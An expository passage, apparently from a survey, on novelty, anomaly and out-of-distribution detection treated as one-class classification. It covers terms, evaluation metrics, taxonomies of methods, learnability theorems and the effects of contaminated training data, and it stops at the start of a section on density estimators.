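# Novelty and anomaly detection as one-class classification: how detectors recognise data unlike the training set and where they fail

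## The task, its terms and how reviews sort the methods

Novelty detection is the task of recognising that an input differs from the data a model learned from. Banks use it to catch odd card payments, network operators to catch intruders, and factories to catch defective parts. *A review of novelty detection* (Pimentel, Clifton and colleagues, 2014) treats it as one-class classification, which means learning to tell one well-sampled class from everything else using only, or almost only, examples of that class. The well-sampled class supplies the normal data, which come from the distribution the detector should accept. This distribution can take any form, so "normal" does not mean Gaussian here. An anomaly is any input that does not come from that distribution.

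### Learning from one class

An engineer who wants to monitor a pump can collect healthy readings cheaply while it runs normally. To collect failure readings in the same way, the engineer would have to break pumps in every way they can fail, including ways nobody has seen yet. *A survey of outlier detection methodologies* (Hodge and Austin, 2004) gives the example of aircraft engines, where sabotaging one just to record how it runs when damaged would be extremely expensive.

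The usual classifier, trained on examples of two or more classes, is poorly suited to this problem. Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, describe a classifier that has learned to separate fruits from vegetables. Given a cat, it will label the cat a fruit or a vegetable, because it has no other labels. Adding a few known faults to the training data does not solve the problem. Suppose healthy vibration in the pump averages 2 millimetres per second with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the only faults on record are worn bearings, which vibrate at about 8. A two-class classifier trained on those records will place its boundary somewhere in between, say at 5. If the pump then stalls, its vibration drops to 0, and the classifier labels the pump healthy because 0 is below the boundary.

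A one-class detector learns a model of normality, M, from the healthy readings alone. Here M is only the mean and the standard deviation. From M the detector computes a novelty score z(x), which rises as the input x looks less like the normal data. For the pump, z(x) can be the distance from the mean in standard deviations, |x − 2| / 0.5. The detector labels x abnormal if z(x) exceeds a threshold k. With k = 3, the worn bearing scores 12 and the stalled pump scores 4, so both raise an alarm, while a slightly rough reading of 3 scores 2 and passes. In other detectors M may be a stored list of past readings or a neural network with millions of weights, but they use the score and the threshold in the same way.

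Khan and Madden explain that normal data allow an estimate of the false alarm rate, the share of normal inputs that the detector declares anomalies, but not of how many anomalies it will miss. If the engineer raises k from 3 to 5, the healthy readings will show that false alarms have fallen, but not that the detector now misses the stalled pump. Without examples of anomalies, it is also hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction, or which features to use. Features are the numbers by which a detector represents an input, either measured directly or computed by a neural network. Any claim about missed anomalies therefore rests either on tests with some real anomalies or on an assumption about what anomalies look like.

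### Anomalies, outliers and novelties

Writers use several words for an unusual input, often interchangeably. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, distinguish three of them with an example. If the normal data are pictures of cats, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different process from the one that produces cats. A LaPerm, a rare cat breed, is an outlier because it belongs to the normal distribution but seldom appears. A new breed of cat is a novelty because the distribution of cats has changed.

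All three pictures may well get high scores, and Ruff and colleagues use one word for all three because the methods for finding them are essentially the same. The right response differs, though. An alarm on the dog is correct, while one on the LaPerm is a false alarm, which a detector trained on very few LaPerms will raise often. An alarm on the new breed is a sign that somebody should update M.

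When the normal data are the classes a neural network was trained on, researchers call them in-distribution (ID) and call an anomaly an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. For a network trained to sort cats into twenty breeds, a dog is OOD, and so is a cat of another breed, because none of the twenty labels fits either animal.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Hodge and Austin noted in 2004 that fundamentally identical techniques were being given different names, and they reserved "novelty detection" for systems that learn only from normal data. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Yang, Zhou and colleagues equate novelty detection with the search for unfamiliar classes. They add that people who look for anomalies tend to suspect error or fraud, while people who look for novelties hope to learn from them. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) puts anomaly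 and novelty detection under a single heading. Readers therefore have to check what a paper's training data contained before assuming what one of these terms means.

Reviews also differ on where the term "one-class classification" came from. Khan and Madden trace the idea to Minter's 1975 work on "single-class classification" and credit Moya and colleagues with the present name in 1993. Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Review for One-class Classification*, found "one-class classifier" in a 1989 conference paper by Hush. They also counted articles in the Scopus index as of April 2024: 37,253 under "anomaly detection", 2,149 under "one-class classification" and 1,888 under "novelty detection". Much of the work on one-class problems is therefore published under other names.

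The features a detector needs also depend on the type of anomaly. A point anomaly is a single input that is odd by itself, such as an illegal transaction. A contextual anomaly is odd only in its context. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which is normal in the Antarctic but anomalous in the Amazon rainforest. The relevant probability is p(x | t), where x is the reading and t is the context. A detector cannot recognise this anomaly from the temperature alone. If location is also a feature, the anomaly becomes a point anomaly in a larger feature space.

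A group anomaly is a set of inputs that is abnormal together even though each member may look normal on its own, such as a series of pump starts that are individually normal but happen every minute. Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, add a related kind, the channel-correlation anomaly, for machines with several sensors. If motor current and water flow normally rise together, high current with low flow is suspicious even when both values are within their usual ranges, and a monitor with a separate alarm limit on each sensor would miss it.

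Semantic anomalies, such as a dog among cats, differ from the normal data in what they depict or mean. A cut in the weave of a carpet is a low-level or sensory anomaly, since the picture still shows a carpet. The distinction matters because distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to meaning. Ruff and colleagues note that a dog whose fur resembles a certain cat's can be closer to that cat, pixel by pixel, than two breeds of cat are to each other. Texture and edges may be enough to find the cut, but to find the dog, a detector needs features that track things like whiskers, slit pupils and snout shape, which are hard to learn without labels.

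### Measuring a detector

Researchers usually judge a detector on a test set with labelled anomalies. Suppose it scores ten inputs. The three anomalies score 9.1, 8.0 and 5.2, and the seven normal inputs score 6.5, 4.0, 3.1, 2.5, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.7.

With k = 5 the detector raises four alarms, three of them real, so its precision, the share of alarms that are real anomalies, is 75%. It catches every anomaly, and its false alarm rate is one in seven, or about 14%. With k = 7 it raises only two alarms, both real, so its precision is 100% and its false alarm rate is zero, but it misses one of the three anomalies. Neither setting is better in general, and researchers comparing two detectors often prefer a measure that does not depend on k.

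The most common such measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold k falls. The area under it is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. Three anomalies and seven normal inputs make 21 pairs. The anomaly scores higher in 20 of them, and in the other it scores 5.2 against the normal input's 6.5, so the AUROC is 20/21, or about 0.95. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

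FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. Lower is better. Accepting six of the seven normal inputs would be only 86%, so here the detector has to accept all seven, which puts k at 6.5. It then also accepts one of the three anomalies, the one at 5.2, so FPR95 is 33%. The same scores look excellent by the measure that averages over all pairs and mediocre by FPR95. This is because a single badly placed normal input changes the average only a little, but here it sets the threshold. The term "false positive" confuses newcomers. Yang and colleagues follow a common convention and count normal inputs as the positive class, so a false positive is a missed anomaly, whereas in a factory the term would usually mean a false alarm.

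AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against the share of anomalies caught. A standard way to estimate it is to rank the inputs from the highest score down and average the precision at each anomaly. If the anomalies rank first, second and fourth among ten scores, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, which average 0.92. Yang and colleagues warn that two versions are in use, depending on which class counts as positive. With normal inputs as the positive class, the same ten scores give 0.98, so an AUPRC figure is hard to interpret unless the paper names the positive class.

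AUPRC also depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are anomalies, while AUROC and FPR95 do not. If each normal input is replaced with ten copies, there are 70 normal inputs and still three anomalies. AUROC stays at 0.95 and FPR95 at 33%. But the detector now raises ten false alarms before it reaches the third anomaly, so precision at that point falls from 3/4 to 3/13 and AUPRC drops to 0.74. In practice, anomalies are often far rarer than three in 73.

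### How reviews have sorted the methods

There are many ways to compute z(x), and reviews have grouped them by quite different criteria. Markou and Singh (2003), in *Novelty detection*, split their review into two parts according to the discipline each method came from. One part covers statistical approaches, including Gaussian mixtures, hidden Markov models, nearest neighbours, clustering and string matching, and the other covers neural networks. This arrangement is convenient for readers trained in one of these fields, but it shows little about what each method assumes about the data.

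Hodge and Austin still sorted methods by discipline a year later, into statistics, neural networks, machine learning and hybrids. Their more lasting contribution was to distinguish detectors by the information they start with. One kind of system receives a whole unlabelled data set and picks out the most remote points. Another learns from examples labelled normal and abnormal, like the two-class classifier for the pump. A third learns from normal examples only. The difference affects even very simple methods. In Grubbs' method, which they describe, the score is a value's distance from the mean in standard deviations, much as for the pump, but the mean and standard deviation include the value under suspicion. An extreme value therefore inflates the standard deviation used to score it. Among ten readings, no score can exceed 9/√10, or about 2.85, so a threshold of 3 would never raise an alarm.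 The score has no such limit when the mean and standard deviation come from separate healthy data.

In their 2009 survey of anomaly detection, Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar sorted techniques into classification, nearest-neighbour, clustering, statistical, information-theoretic and spectral groups. Spectral methods look for a lower-dimensional space in which the normal data lie. The survey gives the assumption each group needs, so a user can at least ask whether it holds for the data in question. Nearest-neighbour methods, for instance, require normal inputs to lie in dense neighbourhoods and anomalies to lie far from their neighbours. The survey also popularised the division into point, contextual and collective anomalies, the last also called group anomalies.

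Khan and Madden used a narrower scheme. They sorted the one-class literature by the available training data, the field of application and whether the algorithm was a one-class support vector machine, which fits a boundary around the normal data and defines it by a few critical training points. They grouped all other algorithms, from decision trees to neural networks, as "non" methods. They conceded that this might look biased but argued that support vector machines had become a research area of their own. That was fair in 2013. A few years later, most new work used "non" methods, so the division no longer did much to sort the literature.

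In 2014, Pimentel and colleagues sorted the methods into five groups by how they compute the novelty score, and this grouping is still the most useful starting point. Probabilistic methods estimate how densely the normal data fill each region and give a high score where the density is low. Distance-based methods score an input by how far it lies from its nearest normal examples or from clusters of them. Reconstruction-based methods learn to rebuild normal inputs, often from a compressed version, and use the reconstruction error as the score. Domain-based methods draw a boundary around the normal data without estimating the density inside it. The fifth group, information-theoretic methods, needs a fuller explanation.

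### Information-theoretic detection

An information-theoretic detector scores an input by how much it changes the information content of a data set. The usual measure is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of records that take the i-th value. Entropy is zero when all records are identical and grows as they become more varied. The assumption is that normal data are regular and an anomaly disturbs that regularity.

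Suppose a log of ten valve readings contains nine that say "open" and one that says "jammed". Its entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits. Removing the "jammed" reading lowers the entropy to zero. Removing an "open" reading raises it to 0.50 bits, because "jammed" then makes up a larger share of the log. If z(x) is the fall in entropy when x is removed, the "jammed" reading scores 0.47 and each "open" reading scores −0.03. The one-class version starts with only healthy readings and measures how much the entropy rises when a new one is added. Adding "jammed" to nine "open" readings raises it from 0 to 0.47 bits, and adding another "open" leaves it at 0.

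The method needs no assumption about the shape of a distribution and works on categories, for which distance has no obvious meaning, but it has trouble with continuous measurements. Ten different temperatures have an entropy of log₂ 10, and removing any one of them leaves log₂ 9. Every reading therefore gets the same score unless someone groups the temperatures into bins, and the result then depends on the choice of bins. The method also has trouble with large datasets, because a single anomaly changes the entropy very little. For one jammed valve among 10,000 readings, the change is about 0.0015 bits, and ordinary variation in a real log can easily exceed that. If the anomalies come in groups, the detector should look for the set of records whose joint removal lowers the entropy most, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten records out of a thousand. Practical methods have to search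 greedily and may miss the best set.

Information-theoretic methods are also closely tied to probability. The surprise of a record with probability p is −log₂ p, and entropy is the average surprise. A detector that scores inputs by their surprise under a model of the normal data therefore ranks them exactly as a density estimate would. This may be one reason reviews published after 2014 rarely give information theory its own group.

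### What deep learning did to the categories

Sorting detectors by discipline stopped working once neural networks became part of most of them. For example, a network can compress an image into a short list of numbers, and then a Gaussian mixture can estimate the density of those numbers or a support vector machine can draw a boundary around them. Such a detector is both neural and statistical, so classifying it as only one leaves out part of how it works.

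Ruff and colleagues responded by treating the choice of model and the choice of features as separate questions. The model may be probabilistic, a one-class boundary or a reconstruction, and they list purely distance-based methods alongside these three. The features may be shallow (fixed in advance) or deep (learned by a network of many layers). A sphere around raw sensor readings and a sphere around a deep network's output are therefore the same type of model with different features. This separation explains why two detectors with the same scoring rule can differ greatly in their ability to catch semantic anomalies, which the earlier schemes left unclear.

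Yang and colleagues first sorted tasks by whether the detector looks for a change in appearance or a change in class, whether the normal data contain one class or several, whether the system must also name the class of each normal input, and whether it has the whole data set in advance. Their scheme covers anomaly detection, novelty detection, outlier detection, OOD detection and open-set recognition, which means classifying inputs from known classes correctly while rejecting inputs from unknown ones. They then divided the methods for each task into classification, density, distance and reconstruction methods. The main schemes for sorting methods correspond roughly as follows when matched by what the score measures.

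| What the score measures | Chandola and colleagues | Pimentel and colleagues | Ruff and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability density | Statistical | Probabilistic | Probabilistic | Density-based |
| Distance from normal examples or clusters | Nearest-neighbour; clustering | Distance-based | Distance-based | Distance-based |
| Position relative to a boundary around the normal data | Classification (one-class) | Domain-based | One-class classification | Classification-based |
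| Error in rebuilding the input | Spectral; some neural networks under classification | Reconstruction-based | Reconstruction | Reconstruction-based |
| Change in information content | Information-theoretic | Information-theoretic | No group | No group |
| Low confidence of a classifier trained on several normal classes | Classification (multi-class) | No group | No group | Classification-based |

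The most confusing term here is "classification". Yang and colleagues use it both for a boundary around a single class and for the confidence of an ordinary classifier with many classes, although the two need different training data. Hayashi and colleagues argue that a detector is no longer doing one-class classification if it uses labelled examples of other classes, or features from a network trained on such examples. By that standard, the nine best methods on a popular one-class image benchmark do not qualify. The objection is sound as a point about terminology, but a factory that only wants to find broken parts has little reason to avoid such features.

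### The newest surveys

Large pretrained models have complicated the definition of the task. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers detectors built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP was trained on so many images that almost any test picture may resemble one of them, and "unlike the training data" no longer identifies the inputs a user wants to reject. Work on these detectors instead defines an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) if it fits none of the class names the user has supplied. A picture of a dog is OOD for a user who lists only cat breeds, even if CLIP was trained on thousands of dog pictures.

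Miyai and colleagues also found that the five tasks had begun to merge or fade. As of June 2024, they found no papers at the leading conferences that applied such models to open-set recognition, because OOD detection had absorbed its benchmarks. Work on semantic anomalies with a single normal class had nearly stopped. Detectors already scored around 99% on the usual image sets, and Miyai and colleagues suggest that harder sets with finer distinctions could revive this work. Research on detecting industrial defects and OOD inputs remained active.

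A pretrained model can be used in almost any of the older groups of methods, so several surveys now classify methods by the model's role or by whether the user may retrain it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separate methods that may retrain the network from those that must use it as it is, and give large pretrained models their own category. This distinction is useful to an engineer who has bought a model and cannot alter it. *Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection* (2025) distinguishes three roles: an encoder supplies the features, a detector produces the score, and an interpreter explains an alarm. These schemes describe how a system fits together, but a reader who wants to know what its score assumes about the normal data still needs a classification like the 2014 list.

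Surveys with a narrower subject still use the older groups. *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (2025) keeps Pimentel and colleagues' label, "domain-based", for boundary methods. *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares detectors that reconstruct an input with detectors that predict it, and covers combinations of deep networks with clustering and with boundary methods. Prediction matters most for time series, where the detector forecasts the next reading from earlier ones and uses the forecast error as the score. This resembles reconstruction, except that the detector has no access to the reading it must produce.

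Zhong and colleagues, also writing about time series, sort methods by their principle of detection and treat network architecture separately, much as Ruff and colleagues separated model from features. They do this because new architectures quickly replace old ones, and a scheme organised around network types would need a new branch every year or two. By their count of publications from 2015 to 2025, methods that use large language models have grown fastest since 2024, while work on forecasting and statistical detectors has slowed since 2022.

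Hybrid scores are even harder to categorise. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) reports that reconstruction and prediction are still central to the field but that combinations are becoming more common. One system it covers, AD2T, combines reconstruction error, prediction error and a measure of how moments in the series relate to one another, so it doesn't fit in a single category. Its parts can still be examined separately, and each rests on its own assumption about the data.

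Some recent detectors do not train on the task's normal data. *Towards One-for-All Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data* (2026) discusses systems that adapt when they are used. One of them, InCTRL, receives a handful of normal examples along with the test image and scores the image by how it differs from them. These examples take the place of M, so a user can change what counts as normal by changing the examples. That flexibility is limited when one model has to serve many settings. The same paper cites research on surveillance video in which the definition of an abnormal event differed between data sets, which hindered the transfer of a detector from one to another.

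## What a detector must assume about inputs it has never seen

Most one-class detectors rely on the same, often unstated, assumption about where unseen anomalies lie. It is easiest to see in how they choose the region of inputs to accept.

### The smallest region that holds most normal data

Suppose the engineer with the pump tolerates false alarms on a share α of healthy readings, say 5%. Many different regions contain the other 95%. If healthy vibration follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 2 millimetres per second and a standard deviation of 0.5, the intervals from 1.02 to 2.98 and from 0 to 2.82 each contain 95% of healthy readings, but the first is 1.96 wide and the second is 2.82.

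The density level set is the smallest region that holds a share 1 − α of the normal data. Ruff and colleagues define it as

C_α = {x : p(x) > t_α},

where p(x) is the density of the normal data and t_α is the cut-off at which the region holds the required share. The smallest region consists of the densest points because of a simple exchange. Suppose a region includes a patch where the density is 0.1 and leaves out one where it is 0.4. The denser patch needs only a quarter of the width to hold the same share of the data, so swapping the two shrinks the region. No swap helps once every accepted point is at least as dense as every rejected one.

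Statisticians also call this region a minimum-volume set, an idea that *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) credits to Einmahl and Mason in 1992 and Polonik in 1997. A detector that needs only one such region does not have to estimate the entire density. *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015) notes that an ordinary classification algorithm can learn a level set directly.

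A level set is useful only if it is small compared with the space of possible inputs. Ruff and colleagues call this the concentration assumption. It can hold even when normal data has no hard limits. A Gaussian extends to infinity in both directions, yet 95% of it lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The assumption fails for well-encrypted network traffic. Its bytes look uniformly random, so the smallest region that holds 95% of normal messages covers about 95% of all possible messages, and a detector that reads only the bytes can reject only the remaining 5% or so.

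### When low density is the right score

If anomalies are equally likely everywhere in a bounded space, the share of them that a detector misses equals the share of the space it accepts. Suppose the pump's sensor reads from 0 to 10. A detector that accepts readings from 1.02 to 2.98 misses 19.6% of such anomalies, while one that accepts readings from 0 to 2.82 misses 28.2%, though both have a false alarm rate of 5%. The first interval is the level set, the smallest region with that rate, so no other rule with the same rate misses fewer. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) states as a theorem that the level set gives the most powerful test against uniform anomalies at any chosen false alarm rate.

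Ruff and colleagues point out that several well-known methods make this assumption implicitly, including the one-class support vector machine and kernel density estimation, which builds a density from a small bump around each training example. The assumption is a default for when nothing is known about the anomalies, and it rules out places where they cluster. Pump faults do cluster, with worn bearings near 8 and stalls at 0. If worn bearings were the only possible fault, the rule that accepts everything up to 2.82 would be better than the level set, because it would catch an early case at 2.9 that the level set accepts. However, that rule would also accept every stalled pump.

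What counts as "equally likely everywhere" also depends on the choice of measurement. Suppose a machine spreads drops of glue evenly over a round plate of radius 1, and an engineer records each drop's distance r from the centre. The density of r is 2r, because more of the plate lies far from the centre, so a drop near the centre gets a high novelty score. If the engineer records r² for the same drops, every value has the same density and no drop stands out. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using density as a score for this reason, since the quantity a detector should estimate does not depend on the choice of measurement.

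### The ratio that normal data leave open

That quantity is the probability that an input is an anomaly, given its features. If π is the base rate, Bayes' rule gives the odds as

p(anomaly | x) / p(normal | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × [p(x | anomaly) / p(x | normal)].

The first factor is the same for every input, so the best ranking is by the second, the likelihood ratio. Replacing r with r² doesn't change this ratio, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor. Normal data can be used to estimate the denominator, the density of normal inputs, but contain no information about the numerator, the density of anomalies. A detector that scores by low density implicitly treats the numerator as constant, which is again the assumption that anomalies are uniformly distributed.

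It is not even clear what the numerator should describe. Leslie Valiant, a founder of learning theory, remarked in 1984 that one may reasonably discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed but may prefer not to do so for non-elephants (quoted in Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026, *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*).

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem in one dimension. Normal data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and anomalies come from one with mean 2 and variance 1. The likelihood ratio of anomalous to normal data is e^(2x − 2), which increases with x, so x is the right score for these anomalies. A detector that scores inputs by low density instead gives a high score to any input far from 0 in either direction. It therefore rates −3 as more suspicious than 2.5, although the ratio is about 20 at 2.5 and only 0.0003 at −3.

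To calculate the two AUROCs, let X be a random normal input and Y a random anomaly. The difference Y − X has mean 2 and variance 2, so it is positive with probability 0.921, which is the AUROC of ranking by x. Scoring by low density ranks the pair correctly when |Y| > |X|, which happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. The two are independent here and each is positive with probability 0.921, so the AUROC of scoring by low density is 0.921² + 0.079², or 0.855.

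Knowing the anomaly distribution raises AUROC by almost seven points, but only if the anomalies do come from that distribution. If they come from N(−2,1) instead, ranking by x scores 0.079, far worse than chance, while ranking by low density still scores 0.855. If half the anomalies come from each side, ranking by x does no better than chance, and ranking by low density gives the highest possible AUROC.

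Li and colleagues use the example to show that a better model of the normal data can be a worse detector. Suppose the detector models normal data as N(μ,1) and scores inputs by their distance from μ. The true value, μ = 0, fits the normal data best and gives an AUROC of 0.855. Setting μ to −1 fits the data worse but raises the AUROC to 0.919. The AUROC is highest in the limit as μ goes to minus infinity, where distance from μ ranks inputs in the same order as x.

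A single score can also miss some anomalies entirely. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates a 2021 result by Zhang and colleagues that whenever different inputs share the same score, some other distribution produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the normal data. In the pump example, readings of 1.5 and 2.5 both score 1. If a fault reflected every below-average reading to the same distance above the average, vibration would never fall below 2. That would be clearly abnormal over a day of readings, but each reading would score the same as it would have without the fault. The AUROC would be 0.5, and more healthy data would not raise it.

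The choice of features can matter as much as the shape of the density. Li and colleagues describe normal data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that distinguishes breeds will score any dog as far more anomalous than any cat. A user who wants to detect pictures of other animals would be better served by a model that distinguishes only dogs from cats. But a detector cannot learn from the pictures alone which level of detail the user cares about.

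Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. That is the right target, but estimating it from normal data alone requires assuming a distribution for the anomalies. A uniform distribution is a reasonable hedge when the anomalies could lie in any direction, but a poor choice when the user already knows the likely faults.

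### Detection without any assumption is impossible

Learning theorists call detection learnable for a collection of pairs of normal and anomalous distributions if some algorithm, given enough normal data, can come close to the best possible detector for every pair in the collection. They usually measure performance by risk, which is (1 − π) times the false alarm rate plus π times the share of anomalies missed.

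Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) that detection is not learnable if the collection contains every possible pair. This is because some pairs overlap, so the same input could be normal or anomalous. In the example with N(0,1) and N(2,1), the rule with the lowest risk flags inputs above x = 1 if half of all inputs are anomalies, but only those above about 3.3 if 1% are. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which rule to return.

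AUROC does not depend on the base rate, but Fang and colleagues proved a similar result for it. If detection is learnable, the best AUROC against a mixture of two kinds of anomaly must equal the average of the best AUROCs against each kind alone. The Gaussian example violates this condition. The best AUROC is 0.921 against either N(2,1) or N(−2,1) alone, but only 0.855 against an equal mixture of the two.

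Fang and colleagues found that detection is often unlearnable even when normal and anomalous inputs never overlap. They studied sets of decision rules with finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many inputs the rules can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees learnability, and most neural networks have one. It does not guarantee learnability in detection, even without overlap, if the rules can reject any given input and can accept infinitely many. Detection is learnable in some cases, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite and the set of rules is rich enough. Colour images of 32 by 32 pixels form a finite set, but it has about 10^7398 members, so this result is of little practical help. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm will work in every setting.

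*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result by removing the limit on the rules. Suppose the normal readings seem to fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly. However many readings the detector has, the interval may contain a gap so small that none of them would have landed in it anyway, and every anomaly may lie at a single point inside that gap. Normal and anomalous inputs do not overlap, but the detector cannot determine where the gap is, or whether there is one.

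Let λ be the detector's highest expected risk on any such pair. The hole could be around any y, so the detector can accept each y with probability at most about λ/π, or missed anomalies alone would push its risk above λ. On average, it therefore accepts at most about λ/π of the interval. If there is no hole, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − λ/π, so λ ≥ (1 − π)(1 − λ/π), which simplifies to λ ≥ π(1 − π). With a base rate of 10%, the worst-case risk is at least 0.09, compared with 0.10 for simply accepting every input.

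### Conditions that make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri then asked which extra assumptions help, and separated two meanings of "learnable". Detection is uniformly learnable if one sample size, fixed in advance, is enough for every pair of distributions in the collection. An engineer could then decide how many readings to collect without knowing anything about the particular machine. Detection is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always reaches the required accuracy and stops, but the number of readings it needs depends on the machine and no single limit covers all machines.

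The simplest helpful assumption is that every anomaly lies more than a known distance g from every possible normal input. The detector can then accept any input within g of a training example and reject everything else. It never misses an anomaly, so its accuracy depends only on how many false alarms it raises.

Suppose also that no two normal inputs are more than R apart. All normal inputs then lie within R of the first training example, and this area can be cut into m small cells, each no more than g across. One training example in a cell is enough to make the detector accept the whole cell. Cells that each hold less than ε/m of the normal data add up to less than ε, so the detector can afford to miss them. For a cell that holds at least ε/m, the probability that n training examples all miss it is at most (1 − ε/m)^n, which is no more than e^(−εn/m). Adding this up over at most m cells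 gives m·e^(−εn/m), which is no more than δ if

n ≥ (m/ε) ln(m/δ).

With that many examples, the false alarm rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, however the normal data are distributed within their region.

Garov and Chaudhuri's bound on the number of cells is (2√d·R/g)^d for d sensors. For a machine with one sensor, R = 4 and g = 0.5, this gives 16 cells, and about 2,400 readings guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5% with 99% probability. With ten sensors and the same R and g, the bound allows about 10^17 cells, and the guarantee needs about 10^20 readings. A problem that is learnable in theory may therefore need far more readings than anyone could collect. This is a worst case, and data that occupy only a few of the cells need far fewer.

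Without a limit on R, the normal data could lie in any number of widely separated regions, so any fixed sample size would be too small for some machine. The algorithm can still use a first sample to find a ball that holds nearly all the normal data, and then work inside it. The number of further readings it needs depends on the size of the ball, so detection is only non-uniformly learnable here.

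Instead of a gap, a detector can assume that normal and anomalous inputs do not overlap and that the density of either one is smooth, meaning that there is a known limit on how fast it can change. Few inputs of the kind with the smooth density can then lie close to the other kind. If the anomalies have the smooth density, the detector can use distance and accept a small area around each training example, which lets few anomalies in. If the normal inputs do, it can use density and accept only areas with many training examples, which wrongly rejects only the few normal inputs at the sparse edge.

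| Assumption about the normal and anomalous inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A known gap between them | Yes | Yes, if the normal region's diameter has a known limit |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the normal region's diameter has a known limit |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
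| No overlap, and the normal region is convex and its data have a density (two or more dimensions) | Yes | No, even with a limit on the diameter |

Assuming that the normal region is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, may not be enough for reliable detection. Under this assumption, a detector that accepts only what lies inside the outline of its training examples never accepts an anomaly. But if nearly all normal inputs lie exactly on the edge of a circle, the outline of any finite sample is a polygon inside the circle, and the detector rejects nearly all of them. Requiring normal inputs to have a probability density rules this out, but for any fixed sample size, they could still be concentrated in a ring just inside the edge so thin that the sample is too small.

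Ben-David and colleagues study the case where the user knows which family of shapes the normal region belongs to. The natural detector accepts an input only if every shape in the family that contains the training data also contains that input. For intervals, it accepts everything between the smallest and largest readings, which works well. It fails for regions on one side of a straight line, even though a two-class classifier learns such boundaries easily. The normal examples don't determine the line's direction, and intersections of such regions can be polygons with any number of sides, a family with infinite VC dimension.

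Garov and Chaudhuri conclude that detectors may work in practice because real data have helpful properties that the impossibility theorems do not account for. Pictures with different content or style may be well separated, particularly in the features of a suitably trained network. Such separation is plausible for a photograph of a truck among cats, but less so for a dog with cat-like fur, at least in raw pixels. The theorems also let an adversary pick the worst pair of distributions for each algorithm, which no benchmark does. Garov and Chaudhuri concede that their conditions still do not explain the success of detectors across the full range of applications. A user also cannot confirm the separation from normal data alone, because it depends on anomalies that nobody has recorded.

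### Contaminated training data

So far the training data have contained only normal inputs. In practice, as Ruff and colleagues note, it is rare to have data that somebody has confidently labelled as entirely normal. A machine may already have begun to wear out while the engineer was collecting "healthy" readings. If a share η of the training data are unlabelled anomalies, the detector learns from the mixture

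p(x) = (1 − η) p(x | normal) + η p(x | anomaly),

and the level set it estimates belongs to the mixture. What this does depends on where the hidden anomalies lie.

Suppose 5% of the pump's training readings are anomalies spread evenly from 0 to 10. They add the same small amount to the density everywhere, so the ranking of inputs does not change. But the region that holds 95% of the training data must widen from 1.02–2.98 to about 0.76–3.24. The false alarm rate on healthy readings falls from 5% to 1.3%, while the share of uniform anomalies that the detector misses rises from 19.6% to about 25%.

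Now suppose the hidden 5% are all worn bearings, with readings clustered around 8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The centre of this cluster is denser than the edges of the healthy range, so the level set gains a second interval, from about 7.88 to 8.12. The healthy interval hardly moves, but the detector now accepts 78% of worn bearings, a fault that would have been the easiest to catch with a clean training set.

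Ruff and colleagues observe that a larger α generally makes a detector more robust to contamination, because it tightens the region around the densest data, but often causes more false alarms. In this example the island disappears once α reaches about 0.15, but by then about 10% of healthy readings trigger an alarm. The right trade-off depends on η, which the engineer usually does not know and cannot determine from unlabelled readings, since a small cluster around 8 could be worn bearings or a legitimate high-speed setting that the pump uses 5% of the time.

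## Detectors that estimate probability density

The calculations so far assumed that the density p(x) of the normal data is known. A real detector has to estimate it from examples before it can score an input, usually as −log p(x). Density estimators range from a Gaussian with two parameters to neural networks with millions, and they differ greatly in how many examples they need as the number of features grows.

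### From one Gaussian to a mixture

If the pump has one sensor, a Gaussian needs only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the healthy readings. The score is

−log p(x) = (x − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ + ½ log 2π.

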